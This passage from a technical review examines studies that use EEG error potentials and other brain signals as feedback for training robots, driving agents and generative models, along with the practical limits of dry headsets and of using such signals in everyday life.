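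For calibration, each person watched about 350 movements, roughly a fifth of them wrong. This took 25 minutes on average and never more than 45. The device then made 100 movements per run, starting with no knowledge of the task, while the person silently judged each one. Whenever the device reached the target, the software moved it to a new starting position but kept the learned values.

| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
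|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached per run | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Targets reached by random movement | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New targets reached per run | not tested | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| Moves needed late in a run (shortest route = 1) | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Random movement is a weak baseline. A cursor that always moved straight toward its target would reach it about 20 times in 100 moves, since it starts five squares away on average. The learning cursor reached its target about 60 percent as often, while still learning the route during those 100 moves. By the end, it performed about as well as its random moves allowed. If a fifth of the moves are random and half of those go the wrong way, even a perfect policy takes about 1.25 times as many moves as the shortest route.

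The new targets tested whether the decoder worked beyond the task it was calibrated on. During calibration, the arms had moved only towards targets at the top and bottom. People then taught them to reach targets on the left and right, and the arms did just as well. The same decoder worked for the new targets, but the arms had to learn a new policy for each one from scratch.

Iturrate and colleagues also checked whether the decoder was merely detecting which way the device had moved, for instance from the person's eye movements. They used the same features and type of classifier to try to tell the directions apart, looking only at reactions to correct moves or only at reactions to wrong ones. Accuracy was 52, 50 and 49 percent for the three devices, no better than chance. This rules out a simple left-or-right cue but not every eye movement, because someone who looks ahead to where the arm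 should go might glance back whenever it goes elsewhere, whatever the direction.

With both arms, the difference between the brain's responses to right and wrong moves also varied significantly with the direction of movement, a possible sign of the more harmful kind of misreading. The arms still learned, so the variation was evidently too small to stop them.

The signal might also have changed as the device improved, because mistakes became rarer during each run. Decoding accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but most moves late in a run are right, so overall accuracy then depends mainly on specificity, and a fall in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

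Each run lasted about four to five and a half minutes, which is reasonable for 13 positions. But Q-learning updates only one value per reaction, so the learning time grows quickly with the number of positions and actions. Inferring a hidden target from pre-computed routes is faster because each reaction is evidence for or against every possible target. Iturrate and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having the robot store the routes it has learned and later use error potentials only to infer which one the user wants.

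A robot can also try to learn the reason for a reaction and apply it elsewhere. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* does this for an arm that moves around obstacles. Some users dislike the arm passing close to an object, even if it would not hit anything. The software works out how much distance the user prefers through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward rule from examples of good and bad behaviour, and uses that distance to plan later movements. The study found that error potentials can appear while the arm is still moving, when the user expects the path to turn out badly.

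### Learning what a gesture means

In the cursor task, each move determines where the next one starts. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* studied a simpler problem, a contextual bandit, in which an action does not affect the situation the robot faces next. The user made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm moved left, right or forward. The robot had to learn which movement the user meant, with error potentials as its only reward.

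An infrared sensor described each gesture by the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed. For each possible movement a, the software calculated a score from this description, x:

score(a) = θ_aᵀx + c √(xᵀA_a⁻¹x)

The first term is the expected reward, with weights θ_a that the software learns from earlier attempts. The second term measures uncertainty and is large when the robot has seldom tried that movement after a similar gesture. The matrix A_a records those attempts, and c, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much the robot explores. The robot made the movement with the highest score.

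The reward was 1 for "no error" and 0 for "error". The decoder checked each reaction in two time windows, a tenth of a second apart, and the robot received the 1 only if neither window contained an error potential. This catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. The researchers preferred false alarms because a missed error rewards the wrong movement, while a false alarm only withholds a reward.

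Seven people saw an average of 9.6 wrong movements out of 90 with the simulated robot, and seven saw an average of 4.9 out of 60 with the real one. Choosing randomly among three movements would give an average of 60 and 40 wrong movements. But the researchers had already trained the robots on three examples of each gesture, made by another person, with perfect simulated feedback. They did not test how well a robot would do with this training alone. Mistakes became significantly rarer in the second half of the simulated task, which suggests that the brain reactions helped the robot learn.

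A robot that learns well makes few errors, which also makes it hard to measure how well the decoder detects them. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, the decoder's sensitivity with the real robot was 100 percent for five people and 50 and 57 percent for the other two. Each figure is based on four to seven wrong movements. The two people with low sensitivity also saw the most mistakes, six and seven, as one would expect if missed errors harm learning most, but the differences are tiny.

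In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020) compared robots with and without such preparation, and added a fourth gesture partway through. According to the 2022 review, about 10 percent of movements were wrong with preparation and 30 percent without. The unprepared robot also depended more on an accurate decoder. A product could therefore come with sensible default meanings for gestures and use its owner's brain reactions to adapt them.

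### When the person learns too

The user of a gesture-reading robot knows what each gesture should mean, but in other tasks no behaviour is correct in advance, and the person and robot have to find one that suits both. *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) studied this with a guessing game. NAO, a small humanoid robot, secretly chose one of three objects and looked back and forth between the objects and the player. The player guessed the object and pressed a key, and a light on the robot's forehead revealed the answer. An error potential after the light meant that the robot's glances had misled the player.

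Each reaction judged a whole series of glances, often more than a dozen. The software therefore adjusted the probability of every shift of gaze according to how often the robot had made it in that round:

new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) + 0.1 × R × (number of times the robot did a in s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of looking next at a while looking at s, and R is +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". The software then kept the results between 0 and 1 and rescaled them to add up to 1. All probabilities started at 25 percent. If the robot looked from the player to the chosen object twice and to another object once, and the player guessed correctly, the probability of looking at the chosen object would rise to about 35 percent and that of looking at the other object to about 27 percent. The second increase rewards a glance that didn't help the player, but over many rounds the probabilities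 of helpful glances should rise the most.

Sixteen people played, but the decoder did no better than chance in calibration for three of them. For the other 13, it was right 82 percent of the time in live use. Each of them played three runs of 50 rounds with key presses, and the robot started every run with random glances. The typical player's success rate rose from about a third to between 70 and 90 percent. Ehrlich and Cheng counted a run as successful if the player guessed at least 70 percent correctly in three consecutive blocks of ten rounds. Ten of the 13 players had at least one successful run, but only 16 of the 39 runs were successful.

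The robot often ended up staring at the chosen object, as it had during calibration. In about as many cases, it developed an unprogrammed habit of looking back and forth between the player and the object, as if nodding towards the object. Ehrlich and Cheng take this as evidence that the robot and player had adapted to each other.

It is harder to tell how much the brain signal contributed. Players might have learned to read any consistent pattern of glances, and no run used random rewards for comparison. Players with more accurate decoders guessed better, but the decoder recognised right guesses more reliably than wrong ones, so good guessing itself raised the decoder's accuracy. The three people whose decoders had failed provide better evidence that the signal helped, because their guesses did not noticeably improve.

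The computer could also check whether a guess was right without EEG, by comparing the chosen object with the key pressed. In a fourth run, players guessed silently, so only the brain signal could indicate whether a guess was right. In a few cases the robot still learned to stare or nod. This is the most interesting result for a BMI, but without key presses there was no record of how often the players guessed correctly.

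### Retraining a command decoder

Error potentials can also train the decoder of a command BMI. These decoders tend to get worse over time as electrodes shift and the user's mental state changes, and recalibrating them interrupts their use.

When there are only two possible commands and the software detects that it misread one, it can switch the label to the other and add the corrected example to its training data. With more than two commands, it can't determine the right label from the error alone. Some researchers have therefore discarded these examples, but a contextual bandit can learn from them.

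Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*, applied the method from the gesture study to imagined movements. The description x now came from the EEG, and the actions were "left" and "right". On public recordings of nine people, the software learned to read seven people's commands reasonably well but stayed close to chance for the other two. A version with a neural network did no better.

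These tests used recordings and assumed that the software detected error potentials perfectly. With two commands, this gives the algorithm the correct answer after every guess. The results therefore show that the algorithm can learn commands from a reliable yes or no, but not how well it would learn from real error potentials.

The team also recorded people playing a version of the game Snake, in which they imagined hand movements to steer. The computer followed a set path instead of decoding these movements, and it deliberately turned the wrong way 5 percent of the time. Averaged over the 21 people in the analysis, these wrong turns evoked a clear error potential. The imagined movements were harder to detect, perhaps because players had only about two seconds for each. Even on the eight people with the most promising signals, the algorithm did poorly for most. The researchers also shuffled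 each person's data before splitting it into training and test sets, which removes the gradual change over time that the system is meant to correct.

An older live experiment by Roset and colleagues, described in the 2022 review, did include such changes. One healthy person and one with a spinal cord injury opened and closed a hand, or tried to, in four sessions on different days. The command decoder started at chance and learned from error potentials until it was nearly as accurate as the error decoder, at roughly 64 to 69 percent. For comparison, a decoder kept unchanged from the previous session started above chance but fell below 60 percent as the session went on.

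## Can brain feedback train deep reinforcement learning systems?

The robot arm that Iturrate and colleagues used had 13 positions and at most four directions of movement from each, so the software could store a value for every combination in a table. A robot with a camera or a seven-jointed arm encounters far too many situations for that. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes a description of the situation and outputs a value or a probability for each action. The robot can then apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

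Deep reinforcement learning systems need a lot of training. In recent studies of brain feedback, training took between 150,000 and a million steps. A person wearing an EEG cap can judge roughly one action every 1.5 seconds, because one reaction has to end before the next begins. At that pace, a person would need more than 62 hours to judge 150,000 actions, and 17 days without a break to judge a million.

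A programmer can train a robot without human feedback by rewarding it only when it finishes the task. This sparse reward is easy to write, but a robot that starts with random movements may never finish and so never receive it. A dense reward also gives the robot credit for progress, such as getting closer to the goal, but someone has to work out what counts as progress.

Researchers have tried three ways to get more training from a short EEG session. One is to use the brain signal to supplement a sparse reward until the robot can earn that reward by itself. Another is to ask for the person's judgement only where it could change what the robot does. The third is to train a model to predict the brain's response, so that the person no longer has to be present.

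Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish two reasons for giving a learner human feedback: to help it master a task at all, and to make it learn the behaviour the person intended. Nearly all the experiments on deep reinforcement learning have tested the first. In these experiments, a program already specifies the goal, and the brain signal helps the robot reach it after fewer attempts.

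### Shaping a sparse reward

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) used reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide a learner that would otherwise seldom earn any. In the simplest version, a person watched all of the training, and the software subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the decoder detected an error potential. This sped up learning, but the person had to judge every move.

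Their alternative collects all the judgements before training starts. A search program first plays the game, and the person watches a limited number of its attempts from beginning to end. In each state s, the program picks the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier attempts that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program took the action there. As in the gesture study, the second term favours actions that the program has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The person therefore sees a variety of moves without spending the session on hopeless ones.

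The software then looks for values, Q_h, that would explain the person's judgements. It assumes that she would choose action a with probability

π_h(a | s) = exp(Q_h(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q_h(s, a′) / α)

where the sum covers all the available actions and α sets how strongly she favours the best one. The software adjusts Q_h to make actions probable if they evoked no error potential and improbable if they did. A single misread reaction shifts these probabilities without settling the matter.

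To turn the values into rewards, the software reverses the reasoning of Q-learning. It takes the reward for a move to be the move's value minus the discounted value of the best move that follows:

r_h = Q_h(s, a) − γ max Q_h(s′, a′)

Xu and colleagues also add a correction to each state's values to smooth out these rewards. The software can now calculate a reward for any move, including moves that the person never saw. On attempt number k, the learner receives

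r = r_game + 3 exp(−k / 80) × r_h

The weight on the person's judgement starts at 3 and falls to 1 after 88 attempts and 0.15 after 240. By then the game's reward largely determines what the program learns, which limits the lasting damage from misread brain signals.

Five people watched three games. In one, a cursor moved along a line of 20 squares. The other two, a maze and a game of catching a falling egg, used grids of 100 squares. Xu and colleagues report that their method made learning 2.25 times as fast and needed 76 percent fewer judgements.

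They also used a decoder trained on one game to read reactions to another. Calibrating it on the new game would have required a list of right and wrong moves, and the robot could have learned from that list without the person's feedback.

### Guiding the first attempts

*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did not include the brain signal in the reward. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a room with obstacles by moving forward 30 centimetres or turning 30 degrees left or right. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision and one for every other step.

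After calibration, the person watched the robot for 25 minutes, which gave about 1,000 decoded reactions. A small neural network learned from these reactions to predict which actions the person would approve of. It had a single layer of 16 units between its input and output, because a larger network could easily have fitted the noise in so few reactions.

The person could then take off the cap. At first, the small network had an 80 percent chance of steering the robot for the whole of each practice attempt. This chance fell steadily to zero by the middle of training. The small network steered imperfectly, but it brought the robot to the goal often enough for a second network to learn from the sparse reward. The second network eventually did better than the first.

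With simulated feedback, the method worked when at least 60 percent of the labels were correct. In live sessions with seven people, it succeeded for the five whose decoders were 60 to 67 percent accurate but failed for the two whose decoders were 56 and 57 percent accurate.

Using an unreliable signal this way is safer than treating it as the reward, because a decoder that consistently misreads one kind of movement can only waste some of the robot's early attempts or, at worst, keep it from finding the goal.

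But the task was very narrow. Akinola and colleagues kept the goal fixed because 1,000 labels were too few to teach the robot to find a moving one. The robot also always started within the same square of 20 by 20 centimetres, so it had to learn little more than one route of 17 to 19 steps. A dense reward based on the robot's distance and direction from the goal also solved the task. Since the method takes nearly an hour of a person's time, including calibration, it would be worth using only where such a reward is hard to write.

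### Asking only where it matters

As a next step, Akinola and colleagues suggest active learning, in which the software chooses the examples for a person to label. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier system of this kind, in which a model trained on error potentials guided a robot only when the robot's uncertainty was high.

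As with the robot at the crossing, feedback is useful only if it could change the choice. Suppose the decoder is right 65 percent of the time. In a corridor where going forward has a 90 percent probability of being correct, one detected error lowers that probability to 83 percent, so the robot would still go forward. At a fork where left and right seem equally likely, a detected error after choosing left lowers the probability of left from 50 to 35 percent, making right the better choice. The software should therefore request feedback at the fork rather than in the corridor.

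Relying on brain signals limits how selective a robot can be about the choices it shows its user. Unlike labeling a photograph, judging a turn requires knowing where the robot is and where it is going, so Xu and colleagues showed complete attempts. A robot that acts only on difficult choices will also make more mistakes in front of its user, and error potentials shrink as mistakes become common.

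### Brain signals or key presses?

If a person has to watch anyway, she could press a key. Xu and colleagues argue that EEG is more accurate, quicker and more comfortable. They asked anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to watch a program move through a maze. The program moved correctly 80 percent of the time, and the workers pressed one key for right moves and another for wrong ones. After excluding people who had responded to fewer than half of the moves, the researchers found:

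| Time between moves | Right moves marked correctly | Wrong moves marked correctly | Reaction time for wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 74.1% | 53.4% | 0.54 seconds |
| 1 second | 69.8% | 52.6% | 0.45 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 56.4% | 21.6% | 0.20 seconds |

The comparison puts key presses at an unfair disadvantage. Online workers may pay less attention than laboratory volunteers, and these workers had to press a key after every move rather than only after mistakes. At the fastest speed, many presses were probably late responses to the previous move, since 0.2 seconds is hardly enough time to judge a move and press a key. At the slowest speed, key presses also gave feedback sooner than EEG, because the EEG decoder needed 0.8 seconds of data after each move.

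In 2023, Vukelić and colleagues extended the method of Akinola and colleagues to a simulated robot arm that could move in six directions. The arm moved a block past obstacles on a grid of 4,851 positions. Three people trained the guiding network through dry EEG electrodes, and three others trained it by pressing "y" or "n". The researchers report that brain feedback significantly sped up learning, with results comparable to those from key presses.

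With three people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large difference between the two methods. The participants also saw a green arrow showing the best direction for each move, so they only had to notice whether the arm followed it. The computer had calculated the arrow and could have given the same feedback without them. The study shows that EEG can provide a simple judgement as feedback for deep reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether people can teach a robot something the computer hasn't already calculated.

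### Robot arms trained on recorded reactions

In 2025, two studies from Korea University applied reward shaping to a simulated arm with continuous movements. The arm had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal.

Kim and colleagues used the decoder's confidence instead of its yes-or-no label. If p is the estimated probability of an error potential, the brain reward is

r_brain = 1 − p

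They added this to a sparse reward for success, with penalties for collisions, and tried weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the brain signal. The highest weight worked best. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of test attempts with brain feedback, compared with none for the sparse reward alone and 54 percent for a dense reward based on an ideal path.

The follow-up, by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula to

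r = r_task + α (0.5 − p)

An uncertain reading, with p near 0.5, now adds almost nothing, while a confident "error" lowers the arm's reward. For a given weight, the two brain rewards differ only by a constant per step. That constant matters if the arm can affect how long an attempt lasts, because rewarding the arm on every step can train it not to finish.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
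|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain feedback. It also had the fewest collisions, and the researchers suggest that the strong brain signal made it too cautious. Results varied widely between training runs, and at the best weight the success rate had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The fall from 37 to 14 percent is a reason to choose the weight carefully, but the exact best value probably means little. The earlier study found 0.7 best with a different formula and a shorter training period.

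Both studies used EEG from a public set of recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot instead of the arm. The software fed these recordings to the decoder as if they were live. Each recorded reaction in the first study lasted two seconds, so a person would have needed 83 hours to react separately to each of the study's 150,000 steps.

Neither paper explains how the software matched recordings to the arm's movements. If it played a recorded reaction to a mistake whenever the simulated arm made one, it was already detecting the arm's mistakes without the EEG, which only added realistic misreadings. If it played the recordings in their original order regardless of what the arm did, they contained no information about the arm, and something else must have caused the improvement. Repeating the test with the recordings in random order would show which method the software used.

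In either case, the results can't show that the arm learned what people prefer. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method teaches the arm to stay as far from obstacles as people would like, but none of the 12 participants saw those obstacles.

### What a slower signal can grade

An error potential is tied to a single moment. A person who watches a robot for a while also forms a general impression of how well it is doing, and fNIRS might be suited to measuring that impression. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with an fNIRS headband, which measured blood oxygen behind the forehead. In some sessions participants watched a program perform a task, and in others they controlled it themselves. The three tasks were placing a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft on the moon and playing Flappy Bird.

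The programs they watched played well at first, then badly from a random moment until the end of the attempt. A decoder examined 5 to 7 seconds of data at a time, because the signal lags behind events by about that long. Its average F1 score was 0.67 for telling good play from bad, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and 0.46 for separating good, poor and very bad play, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

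Such a signal could indicate that a robot's last few seconds had gone badly, but not which of its movements caused the problem. A reinforcement learning system could use it to score a whole attempt.

Other models estimated how far each action was from what ten near-optimal programs would have done. When people only watched, these estimates accounted for 77 percent of the variation in that distance. This seems surprisingly good next to an F1 of 0.67 for simply telling good from bad. The windows started only one or two seconds apart, so they overlapped, which may be one reason. If some windows from an attempt were in the training data and their neighbours were in the test data, a model could score well by identifying which attempt a window came from.

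The decoders mostly failed on new people. Only the task of watching the robot arm showed some promise, with an F1 of 0.54 for distinguishing good play from bad. Adding a fifth of the new person's own data raised the average scores by 17 percent for two grades and 41 percent for three, from a very low level. Participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring", which is a problem for any method that relies on their attention. Santaniello and colleagues have not yet trained a program with these signals.

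### Predicting the brain's response

A model that can predict how a person's brain would respond to a scene can supply a reward at every step of training without the person present. Zhuang and colleagues did this for a simulated car. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive close behind another car that braked without warning every few seconds.

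The brain response was a P300, which follows rare or surprising events, rather than an error potential. It was larger when participants had to brake than when a computer braked for them. The researchers divided the events evenly into those with strong responses and those with weak ones, then trained a network to use images of the road to predict which group an event belonged to. The network was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

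They then trained a program to control the car's accelerator and brake. At each step it received

r = −p + r_gap − 100 (if it collides) − 1 (if it stands still)

where p is the predicted probability of a strong brain response, and r_gap rewards a suitable distance from the car in front. The program therefore learned to avoid scenes that would probably have startled a human driver or demanded a quick reaction.

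For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues trained another program with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit language models to people's preferences. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips and said which they preferred. A model then learned a score R for each clip, such that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

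and the program trained on that score. The table gives average driving scores out of 100, which combine the distance covered with penalties for collisions:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 | 45 |
| Imitation of human drivers | 55 | 29 |
| Stated preferences (RLHF) | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

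The brain-trained program had the highest average score in both tasks, though each average comes from five training runs with very different results. For emergency braking, the standard deviations of the two highest scores were 31 and 39 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The program's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is much larger.

It is less clear that the advantage came from brain data. A network that recognises scenes with strong brain responses may only be detecting that the car in front is close and slowing down, which software in a simulator can calculate directly. The researchers did not test a program that received such a hazard warning in place of the predicted brain response, so the EEG may have been a roundabout way to label dangerous scenes.

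The two kinds of feedback also measure different things. A person comparing two clips can prefer the smoother or more polite driving, and their answer covers the whole clip. A P300 shows that an event was striking or demanding, whether or not the car handled it well. A program trained to avoid triggering P300s may learn to keep its distance but not how its passenger likes it to take corners.

Brain signals are often proposed as a way to save people the work of stating preferences. The 2,000 comparisons took about ten hours, and the EEG recordings for the braking task alone took about eight (four six-minute sessions for each of the 20 people), not including the time to fit the caps. Brain signals would save time if one model could serve many tasks, but the current model works only for the situations it was trained on.

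The earlier formula for misread answers allows a rough comparison of stated preferences with error potentials. A stated preference that is right 90 percent of the time conveys 0.53 bits, or 1.8 bits a minute at the pace of this study. An error potential decoded with 65 percent accuracy conveys only 0.07 bits, but a person can produce one every 1.5 seconds, which gives 2.6 bits a minute. Key presses every 1.5 seconds with 90 percent accuracy would give 21 bits a minute. Brain feedback can therefore match the information rate of stated preferences because people judge every action as it happens, but key presses are much better where people can make them reliably.

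### Language models and image generators

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the proposals come from an image generator rather than a robot. Ten people each looked at 130 generated images alongside the descriptions that had produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The researchers kept only trials in which people gave the same answer twice. A decoder first trained on a large collection of other EEG recordings told satisfied from unsatisfied reactions with 81 percent accuracy. EEGNet, trained only on the new data, reached 70 percent.

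When the decoder indicated that the user was dissatisfied, a language model compared the image with the original description, rewrote the description and had the generator try again, up to five times. With GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65 percent at the first attempt to 92 percent at the end. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker generator, it rose from 3 to 28 percent.

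These figures compare the final images only with the first ones, so they don't show how much the EEG contributed. The brain signal determined whether to try again, while the language model identified what was wrong. If every image from GPT-4o had an independent 65 percent chance of success, a second attempt would raise the share of satisfied users to 88 percent and a third to 96 percent, as long as the loop stopped when an image succeeded. The study lacks a comparison with a loop that always makes five revisions or stops at random.

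Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who can't easily speak or type, for example because of motor neurone disease. But they trained the decoder on EEG recorded between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before each button press, and the software used the press to locate that window. For someone who can't press a button, the system would need another way to find the right moment.

The experiment also did not train a language model or image generator. The user's reactions changed only the description of the image she was looking at, so the models would be the same for the next user.

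Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain signals in training itself. In ordinary RLHF, a language model learns to give answers that score well on a model of people's ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Donoso adds a term for the brain:

J = average of [r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Here x is the user's request, y is the answer, r is the score from the model of people's ratings, and B measures how much the person's brain seems to value the answer. The last term is a penalty that compares the model being trained, π, with the original, π_ref. α and β set the weights of the brain signal and the penalty.

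People could read only a tiny fraction of the answers that a language model produces during training, so another model would have to predict B for the rest, much as Zhuang and colleagues predicted responses to road scenes. Donoso also suggests using brain signals that indicate confidence to give more weight to ratings that people are sure of. This seems more modest, because people would still state their preferences and the brain signals would only affect how much each one counts.

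Donoso's proposal is purely theoretical. The signals that Donoso considers most promising come partly from regions deep in the brain, which EEG can't measure well. Recording them would require people to lie still in a brain scanner while they rate answers. Donoso cites the image experiment as possible early evidence, but the approach would have to improve a trained model more than the same people's ratings do, which the experiment didn't test.

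## Could this be used in everyday life, and what would it risk?

Work on correcting robots with error potentials has hardly left the laboratory. In October 2025, Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases for research that used the signal to improve how people and robots work together, leaving out articles that only developed decoders. They reviewed 13 studies, all done in laboratories. In five of them, the researchers decoded the recordings afterwards, so the person's reaction had no effect on the robot.

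Participants in such experiments usually sit still under a carefully fitted cap and have little to do but watch. A driver or a factory worker moves around, thinks about other things and sometimes gets bored, and any of these can weaken or hide the brain's response.

### Busy and bored users

In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm stopped unexpectedly while people did mental arithmetic. The 24 participants held the arm by two handles and moved it towards targets on a large screen, as if blasting rust off a surface. The answer to each arithmetic problem determined the next target, and the problems ranged from 9 − 1 to 423 − 187.

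Harder sums weakened both the negative wave and the later positive one. With the hardest sums, the positive wave may not have been detectable. The paper reports this wave as significant, but its test statistic (t = 1.08 with 23 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the printed 0.044.

Workload may not be the only cause of the smaller response. People doing harder sums also pushed with less force and moved the arm more slowly, so it stopped less abruptly. Across participants and levels of difficulty, a weaker push went with a smaller response.

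John and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the size of the response from the two seconds of EEG before the stop. If this worked live, a robot could detect when its user was too preoccupied to react, and would not have to treat the lack of an error potential as agreement.

Physical work had a different effect in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*. Twenty-five people held a board in both hands and kept a ball from rolling out of a marked area. At the same time, they imagined hand movements to move a cursor, which went the wrong way 30 percent of the time. The averaged brain response hardly differed between a light rubber ball, a heavy metal ball and no ball. Single reactions were harder to decode with the heavy ball, though:

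| Task | Decoder calibrated on the same task | Decoder calibrated without a ball |
|---|---|---|
| No ball | 67.6% | – |
| Light ball | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Heavy ball | 61.3% | 60.7% |

Only the lowest of these balanced accuracies differed significantly from the result without a ball. If right and wrong movements were equally common and equally easy to recognise, a fall in accuracy from 67.6 to 60.7 percent would cut the information in each reaction from 0.09 bits to 0.03. So a worker should probably calibrate the decoder while doing the job rather than resting.

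The researchers discarded every trial in which the ball left its area, because that slip could also evoke an error potential. A live system can't discard such moments as easily. If a driver brakes too late and notices it just as the arrow appears, the decoder may misclassify her reaction to her own driving as a rejection of the turn.

Boredom is likely to be a problem with any machine that works well. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment by Fuji and Natsume in which people helped a simulated robot explore a large maze. The robot drove by itself and used their input at junctions, much like the robotic wheelchair at a crossing. It took a wrong direction in 30 percent of trials. In the second half of the task, some participants felt bored and their error potentials shrank. By then they had also seen many wrong turns and may have been tired, so boredom is only one possible explanation.

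### Movement and gradual mistakes

Driving adds electrical and mechanical noise to EEG recordings. In Protzak and Gramann (2018), *Investigating Established EEG Parameter During Real-World Driving*, 15 people drove a Volkswagen along a disused runway at 40 km/h while talking to what they believed was a speech recognition system. They said a name and the car played it back, but a fifth of the time it played only the last syllable. Another 15 people did the same task at a desk. The incomplete names evoked a clear P300 in both groups.

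However, the software rejected 28.9 percent of the drivers' recordings as too noisy, compared with 14.1 percent at the desk. If a car counted every unusable recording as agreement, a decoder that detects 73.5 percent of errors in clean data would detect only about 52 percent on the road. The runway was also straight and empty, so drivers had little reason to turn their heads.

Gradual mistakes, such as a robot drifting slowly off course, are another difficulty. In *Detection and Estimation of Cognitive Conflict During Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, the brain response was weaker when a robot arm gradually became harder to move before an unexpected event than when it resisted abruptly. The multitasking study cites similar results from virtual reality. People produced the usual error potential when an object suddenly vanished from their hands, but when they learned of a failure only at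 the end of the task, the response had a different shape and was harder to classify.

Engineers generally want robots to move smoothly, but smooth movement makes a robot's mistakes harder to detect in EEG. The robot could announce each choice with a light or an arrow. The announcement would give the decoder a starting time, but it would also give the user a clear moment to press a button instead.

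### Headsets in 2025 and 2026

Laboratory EEG caps use wet electrodes, with gel or paste between metal and skin. Dry electrodes touch the skin directly. Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials*, compared three commercial dry headsets with a standard wet system. All 32 participants wore all four devices on each of two days, and trained technicians fitted them:

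| | Standard wet EEG | DSI-24 | Quick-20r | zEEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | 24 minutes | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Clean-up time | 17 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Comfort (0 to 10) | 8.2 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The wet system had 11 extra electrodes, which explains some of the difference in set-up time. Even so, 11 minutes of set-up with a technician's help is a long time before a drive to work. The dry headsets were no more comfortable, and comfort declined over the session.

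All the headsets recorded the P300 about equally well. But below 6 cycles per second, where much of the error potential lies, the dry recordings agreed poorly with the wet ones and varied from day to day. The P300 also consists of slow waves, but Paillard and colleagues averaged it over 25 to 35 sounds per session, while a car has to detect a reaction from a single instance. Head movements and jaw clenching also disturbed the dry headsets more than the wet one.

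Other results are more encouraging, at least for people sitting still. In *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype*, Pan, Ding and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 seated people with wet and dry electrodes at the same time. The dry recordings showed which flickering target a person was looking at in 80 percent of cases, and the wet ones in 81 percent. The two types also did equally well with imagined movements. The study did not test error potentials, but *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* shows that these appear in averaged recordings from both kinds of electrode. The first two peaks came 24 milliseconds later in the dry recordings, so a decoder fitted to one system may need adjusting for the other.

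Brain signals are much harder to record cleanly when the user is walking. For *WearBCI Dataset*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 36 people wear eight dry electrodes while they sat, moved their heads and arms, walked at up to 4 km/h and followed a short indoor route. The faster they walked, the more the recordings differed from those made at rest. The researchers then tried six methods for cleaning the data. The three traditional methods did worse as movement became more varied. The other three, all neural networks, produced recordings that looked more like those at rest, but an automatic classifier labeled under 35 percent of the components as brain activity, compared with 68 percent at rest. The networks had apparently removed brain signals along with the noise.

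This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the reference was a person sitting with closed eyes, whose brain activity itself differs from a walker's. But none of the eight electrodes was on the midline at the top of the head, where the error potential is strongest and hair gets in the way of a dry electrode.

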